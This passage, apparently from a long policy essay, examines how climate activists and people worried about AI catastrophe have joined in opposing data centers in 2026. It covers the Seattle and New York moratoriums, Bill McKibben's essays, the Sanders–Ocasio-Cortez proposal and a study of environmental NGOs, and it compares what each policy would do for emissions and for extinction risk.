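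Other decisions had several causes. Duke Energy, a utility unrelated to the university study, cited data centers when it planned to run several coal plants in the Carolinas into the late 2030s. But North Carolina's legislature had repealed the state's 2030 target for cutting power-plant emissions in July 2025, so the company was under less pressure to close the plants.

Joshi's most striking example is from Australia. The Climate Change Authority, which advises the government, had considered recommending that the country cut emissions by 65 to 75 percent by 2035. It settled on 62 to 70 percent, which Joshi attributes partly to the growth of data centers, and the government adopted that range. The authority exists to promote climate action and has nothing to gain from selling gas, so by Lamb and Mattila's tests this was probably not a delaying tactic, though it left Australia with a weaker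 target.

Critics sometimes overstate the effect. In the Irish Times article *Artificial intelligence spells a real climate disaster*, Jennie Stephens, a professor of climate justice, compares technology companies' lobbying to the fossil-fuel industry's long campaign of obstruction. She also writes that data centers around the world have "eliminated the possibility" of meeting the Paris climate agreement. That can't be right, because data centers account for only about half a percent of energy-related carbon dioxide. Her point is stronger for Ireland, where data centers could use 30 percent of the electricity by 2030.

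### Whether extinction warnings have delayed climate policy

Klein, McKibben, Joshi and Stephens blame fossil-fuel expansion on the AI race, promises about AI and AI's demand for electricity. None of them cites a climate law, permit or budget that was delayed by warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The officials most responsible for expanding fossil fuels in the United States reject these warnings, which Trump calls a hoax. If governments heeded the warnings and paused the development of advanced AI, utilities would lose a major reason to build gas plants.

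Warnings about AI catastrophe could still harm the climate indirectly. Anthropic argues that cautious companies should lead in AI, which commits it to using enormous amounts of power. In July 2025 the company estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 and asked the government to speed up permits. But it justified the request by citing competition with other countries, not the risk of extinction.

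The other possibility is fatalism. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 has little reason to care about sea levels in 2100, much as the doomers Mann describes see no point in cutting emissions. But McKibben signed the extinction statement and still campaigns on climate. Researchers could find out how typical he is by asking people, in a survey like Rhodes and Kulin's, whether AI has made climate policy pointless, and checking whether those who say yes support weaker climate policy.

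## Joint opposition to data centers and what still divides the two camps

The data centers that create demand for new gas plants are also used to train the AI systems that some people fear will kill everyone. In 2026, climate advocates and AI catastrophe advocates therefore opposed the same projects, usually alongside neighbors who cared more about noise, water and electricity bills.

Many climate advocates began fighting data centers after a political defeat. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on December 31, 2025, having lost hope of influencing a hostile federal government. Its campaigns director, Saul Levin, had already started a group chat for opponents of data centers, and by June it had about 350 members in 40 states. *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes others who made the same move, including local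 branches of the Sunrise Movement, the youth group that made the Green New Deal famous in 2018, which have campaigned against data centers in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, Michigan. Levin says organizers don't care whether neighbors object to a data center because of climate change, its looks or hatred of AI, since "all of us think this is a bad project".

In December 2025, more than 200 groups called for a national moratorium on new data centers. By June 2026, more than 500 groups, most of them environmental, had signed a letter to Congress asking for one. The signers included Greenpeace USA and Third Act, a group for older activists that Bill McKibben founded. The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy did not sign.

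The Sierra Club says data centers "can and should be powered with renewable energy". Thomas Meyer of Food and Water Watch, which organized the letter, thinks this only moves the problem. He points out that Amazon outbid a Washington utility at auction for an enormous solar farm in Oregon, leaving the utility to look elsewhere. His objection is strong where developers compete for a limited number of clean projects, but weaker where a data center pays for one that nobody else would have built.

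### Seattle and New York

In April 2026, Seattle residents learned that developers had proposed five large data centers in the city, which together would have needed about a third as much power as Seattle uses on a typical day. The climate group 350 Seattle joined the campaign for a moratorium. Nivi Achanta, who runs another local climate group, told Yoder that the campaign was "a very good on-ramp" for people who felt powerless about climate change. Members of her group watched the council debate over drinks, as entertainment.

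The Seattle City Council voted 9–0 on June 9 to stop accepting applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly the load of 16,000 homes) for one year, and the mayor signed the ordinance two days later (Seattle City Council, 2026). One council member, who would have stopped AI development altogether if she could, said, "This is Seattle's position on AI and data centers." The Seattle Times opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called the measure symbolic politics with real costs.

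According to GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI*, the ordinance lets each of the about 30 data centers already operating in the city expand by up to another 20 megavolt-amperes. If all of them expanded by the full amount, they would add as much load as about 480,000 homes, more than the five proposed centers would have needed. Few are likely to grow that much, but the moratorium limits new sites more than it limits electricity use.

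The climate case for Seattle's pause is also indirect. The city's utility gets most of its electricity from dams, so the pause could raise emissions if developers build in states that burn more gas instead. Activists have a better argument statewide, because new gas infrastructure for data centers could add 13.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 14 percent of Washington's current emissions.

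On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on data centers. Her order pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write new rules. The legislature had passed a bill that went further, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation's First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Hochul's office called that bill complex and said it needed more work, the Associated Press (2026) reports. The AP also reports that New York had not yet attracted the largest data centers.

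Developers did want to build data centers in New York. The law firm Linklaters' summary, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026), puts requests to connect data centers to the state's grid at nearly 12 gigawatts in May. Many were probably speculative. If the estimate that developers file five to ten requests for every data center they build holds in New York, only 1.2 to 2.4 gigawatts would have opened.

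### How much the opposition has stopped

The same caution applies to the 75 or more projects that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026. The count includes projects that may still go ahead and others that might have failed anyway. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds that campaigns do best against early proposals that had little chance of completion, while well-funded, later-stage projects usually survive. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the community of 3,000 people, won a settlement and began building.

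Opposition is nevertheless broad. The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026) reports that more than 70 cities and counties had adopted temporary bans by the time Seattle voted. Gallup found that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed building data centers in their area, a gap of 12 points, compared with more than 50 on many questions about climate change. But because Gallup asked about people's own area, some of these opponents may be happy to have data centers in another state, and may have no objection to AI.

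### One moratorium, three arguments

In December 2025, Bernie Sanders urged opponents of data centers to keep up the pressure, warning that the boom would benefit "oligarchs" while working people paid "with higher water and electric bills", as Conley (2025) reported. In February 2026, after meeting AI executives in California, he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" how fast AI was coming, and that the country had to "slow this thing down".

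In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards. They argued that fewer data centers would mean less gas burned, less water used and less pressure on electricity bills. Companies would also have less of the computing power they need to replace workers on a large scale, and developers would find it harder to train systems that could escape human control and cause human extinction.

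All three arguments support a halt to construction, but people who disagree about which harm is worst may also disagree about when construction can resume. New solar farms might satisfy someone worried about warming, but they wouldn't help a programmer who expects to lose her job. The bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders introduced with Greg Casar in September avoids part of this difficulty because it deals with the most dangerous systems directly rather than through the buildings that house them.

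Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have criticized Sanders for adopting extinction arguments. The reasoning in their book *The AI Con* implies that a senator who says AI might end humanity is advertising the product he wants to restrain. Sanders could reply that he also talks about bills and jobs, and that he has attracted a larger audience than most critics of AI hype. But if Bender and Hanna are right that the extinction danger is imaginary, a larger audience means he misleads more people.

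Other opponents of data centers share their skepticism. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 percent of companies' AI pilot projects saved money, and treats this as evidence of hype. Its climate argument doesn't depend on the hype continuing, because utilities are building gas plants to meet the demand they expect. Nolan's *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (The Nation, 2025) tells readers to fear the heat from AI's power plants rather than "hostile super robots". These writers and Sanders can oppose the same data center, but they disagree about what the AI inside it can do.

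### What McKibben thinks

McKibben has done more than any other prominent climate advocate to join the two causes. In February 2026 he called the demand for a moratorium "sound" because society should pause before remaking itself and "pouring far more carbon into the atmosphere". He made his fullest argument for joint action in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (McKibben, 2026), published on September 15, three days after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that no industry had asked for such restraint in 40 years of the climate fight, and that Amodei's call might create an opening for common sense "across the entire apocalypse front".

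He credited citizens who had resisted data centers and "a few kids in the AI industry", meaning Jacob Coxon and his colleagues. He described a data center as "a device for burning natural gas" and cited a new Bloomberg forecast that data centers' gas use would grow by 15 billion cubic feet a day in the decade to 2035. Only four countries now use more gas than that. Burning that much would release about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly as much as the International Energy Agency expected in April from all the world's data centers in 2035. But Bloomberg's forecast had more than doubled since December, so it could change as much again.

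McKibben also thought that people were fighting data centers to stand up to unpopular billionaires. He then raised the risk of extinction, writing "Oh, and it might kill us all". He quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of that risk and said it "seems like kind of a big deal". He then drafted a speech for a Democratic presidential candidate, presenting AI as something the richest people on earth have forced on everyone else.

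A week later, during New York's annual climate week, he took up a new version of the distraction charge. Some climate advocates had begun to complain that data centers were drawing attention away from larger sources of emissions. Aniket Shah, who leads sustainability strategy at the bank Jefferies, said that growth in data centers' demand was "not in the top five" causes of the problem. Al Gore said that uncovered landfills emit several times as much as all AI data centers. McKibben (2026), in *Hold my (warm) beer*, conceded the point but did not expect fear of AI to supplant worry about the climate. He had three reasons:

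- The fight over data centers has revived discussion of air pollution, which helps campaigners because solar panels don't cause any.
- Data centers are a large local burden even where their global share is small. In Oregon they took about 23 percent of retail electricity sales in 2025.
- The weather will keep reminding people. A growing El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had already brought sea temperatures level with the 2015 daily record.

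The last reason is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on what campaigners choose to discuss. The other two show that data centers can draw attention to pollution and electricity, but they don't show that this attention carries over to landfills, cars or air conditioning.

On October 6, in *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) called the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" that the world he loves has faced. He also wrote that "serious people" believe AI has a "non-trivial chance of killing most or all of us", and that this is a good reason to "pull the plug on this technology, to the extent we still can". He considers it unconscionable to risk billions of deaths, so even the risk of a disaster that spared most of humanity would be reason enough for him to stop AI.

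McKibben's ranking is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, which implies far more expected deaths than most climate projections for the same period. He may think the true chance is much lower, or he may be comparing harm already under way with harm that hasn't happened. He can oppose data centers without settling this, because both dangers give him a reason to, but he would need to settle it if he had to choose between a climate bill and an AI bill.

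Most of the October essay is about a third worry, that AI takes away the meaning of being human. He gives the example of AI programs that produce imitation New Yorker cartoons with real cartoonists' signatures. He also cites a letter in which leading mathematicians protested that AI was solving their problems without passing on the understanding that comes from the work. Even a perfectly safe, solar-powered AI would do this kind of harm, so neither clean power nor a solution to the control problem would satisfy him entirely.

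### *Falter* and earlier

McKibben was worried about AI before the climate movement lost momentum. The Kirkus review of his 2019 book *Falter* traces his concern to *Enough*, published in 2003. In *Falter*, he named AI and the genetic engineering of human embryos as existential threats alongside climate change.

McKibben was less sure about extinction then. In an interview about the book, Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he said of the disaster scenarios for AI, "Maybe they're true, maybe they're not." He worried that AI would displace people "as the measure of meaning in the world" even if it worked as intended. He also noted that the new technologies made some people on both the left and the right uneasy, and wondered whether they could work together. The campaigns against data centers suggest that they can to some extent, although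 most members joined for more practical reasons.

In another interview that April, Democracy Now!'s *Climate Change, Artificial Intelligence & Genetic Engineering Threaten to Destroy Humanity* (2019), he rejected the idea that people need AI to solve climate change. He said the human brain was "perfectly capable of dealing with this" and had already produced good solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. This was five years before Eric Schmidt's bet on AI. By 2026 he had been writing about both dangers for 23 years, which weakens the charge that he moved from one scare to the next. He did change how seriously he took the risk of extinction, and he attributes that change to people who build the technology.

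### The danger of becoming a Democratic cause

McKibben addressed his September essay to "responsible political leaders—which means, I tremble to say, Democrats". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, republished it as *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*. McKibben praised Senator Jon Ossoff for linking Trump's repeal of an AI safety order to his son's data center investments, and thought most other Democrats were being too timid.

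AI catastrophe advocates have reason to be nervous about such an offer. In 1997, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had begun to have effects, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. Democrats passed the country's largest climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy three years later. A climate law that lasts only three years still keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air permanently, whereas a three-year ban on superintelligence delays the danger, which is useful only if people use the time to make AI safer or reach a more lasting agreement.

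So far AI politics are less divided than climate politics, and Republicans such as Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley have taken the danger seriously. Activists know they need such allies. Lauren Redfield, an organizer with the Washington AI Resistance, told Yoder that her side "can't just rely on the West Coast", since developers propose most data centers in rural areas. A coalition that also asked residents there to support a Green New Deal would lose many of them. Trump's claim that the same people fear AI and warming makes it politically riskier for Republicans to join, and a Democratic campaign on both issues would seem to confirm his claim.

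But staying out of party politics is costly too, because a cause that neither party adopts can wait a long time for a vote.

### What environmental organizations say about AI

Research on environmental organizations suggests that the alliance is shallower than the protests make it look. *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) draws on nine interviews with staff from ten groups and on eight reports and statements. The groups include Greenpeace International, 350.org, WWF-Sweden and several small organizations that work on both digital rights and the environment.

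Low found that small hybrid organizations, networks and individual national branches had led this work early on, rather than large traditional groups. The person responsible was often a technology specialist with many other duties. All the groups had recently written rules for their own use of AI or were writing them, but almost none of the interviewees could confirm that their group had a public position on how governments should regulate AI.

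In their reports, the groups also objected to the concentration of power in a few companies, the use of AI to extract oil and gas, and the spread of climate disinformation. They wanted companies to disclose their energy use and pay for additional renewable power. The idea of "justice" connected digital rights, energy and climate, because the same poor communities often suffer from pollution, bad working conditions and surveillance.

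The main themes Low identified do not include extinction. One interviewee remembered meetings where people discussed AI's biases and even "the collapse of the world and democracy", but said little about the environment. Most interviewees expected AI to settle into ordinary uses once the hype passed, whereas AI catastrophe advocates expect it to become much more powerful.

The study's best-known warning is that environmental groups "can be divided and conquered". The interviewee who said this was talking about movements that work separately, and wanted closer ties with labor and migrant-rights groups. The remark doesn't concern AI catastrophe advocates, so it isn't a call for an alliance with them. The sample is small, and Low had submitted the paper by July 2025, before the biggest campaigns against data centers. The study cites research showing that a common threat unites different movements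 more readily than a common cause, which fits what happened in 2026.

### Where the demands conflict

The table compares what the main proposals would do about each danger.

| Proposal | Effect on the climate | Effect on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers must supply their own new clean power | Removes most of their emissions | None, except where it delays construction |
| A city or state stops permits for a year | Small, and possibly harmful if projects move to dirtier grids | Very small, because developers can train AI elsewhere |
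| A national halt to new AI data centers | Stops growth in their US emissions while it lasts | Slows the growth of computing power, but existing sites can still train stronger models |
| A ban on training more capable AI | Uncertain; ordinary data centers keep running | Large, if governments can enforce it and rivals join |
| Technology companies stop selling AI to oil companies | Possibly larger than the effect of cleaning up data centers | None |

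McKibben's demand that developers bring their own new clean energy meets the climate objection to a data center, but it doesn't reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, because a model is equally dangerous whether it is trained on solar power or gas. If solar and batteries can reach the grid faster than new gas plants, the requirement might even speed up AI development. It would not satisfy Naomi Klein either, who doubts in her interview with the AI Now Institute that building "identical, massive data center clusters" could ever become sustainable.

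A halt to frontier training, the work of producing the most capable models, would do little to directly reduce data centers' electricity use. Most of that electricity goes to sites that don't focus on AI, and the AI sites could keep running existing models. The halt would help the climate mainly by discouraging investors from building data centers for models that nobody would be allowed to train.

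The measures in New York and Seattle select which data centers to stop based on electrical capacity. That makes sense for protecting a power grid, but it treats a large video-streaming center like one that trains frontier AI. Laws about dangerous AI, such as California's Senate Bill 53, instead set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. A halt to construction also leaves companies free to train new models on the machines they already have.

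Some people who fear AI don't want to stop data centers. Anthropic has asked for faster permits, and Andy Masley, who comes from effective altruism, defends most data centers against their environmental critics. Others worry that a pause would create an "overhang", in which computing power builds up unused and developers make a sudden, dangerous leap when the pause ends. This objection applies more to a halt in training alone than to a halt in construction, which would limit how much computing power could accumulate. AI catastrophe advocates who want a long pause in training therefore have a reason to support a data-center moratorium too.

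The alliance will face a harder test when the current moratoriums expire. Seattle's ends in June 2027 and New York's by July, and both governments are using the time to write permanent rules, including on environmental impact and the power grid. If those rules require clean power and protect households from higher bills, many climate advocates and most neighbors could accept new data centers. AI catastrophe advocates would then have far fewer allies in opposing them.
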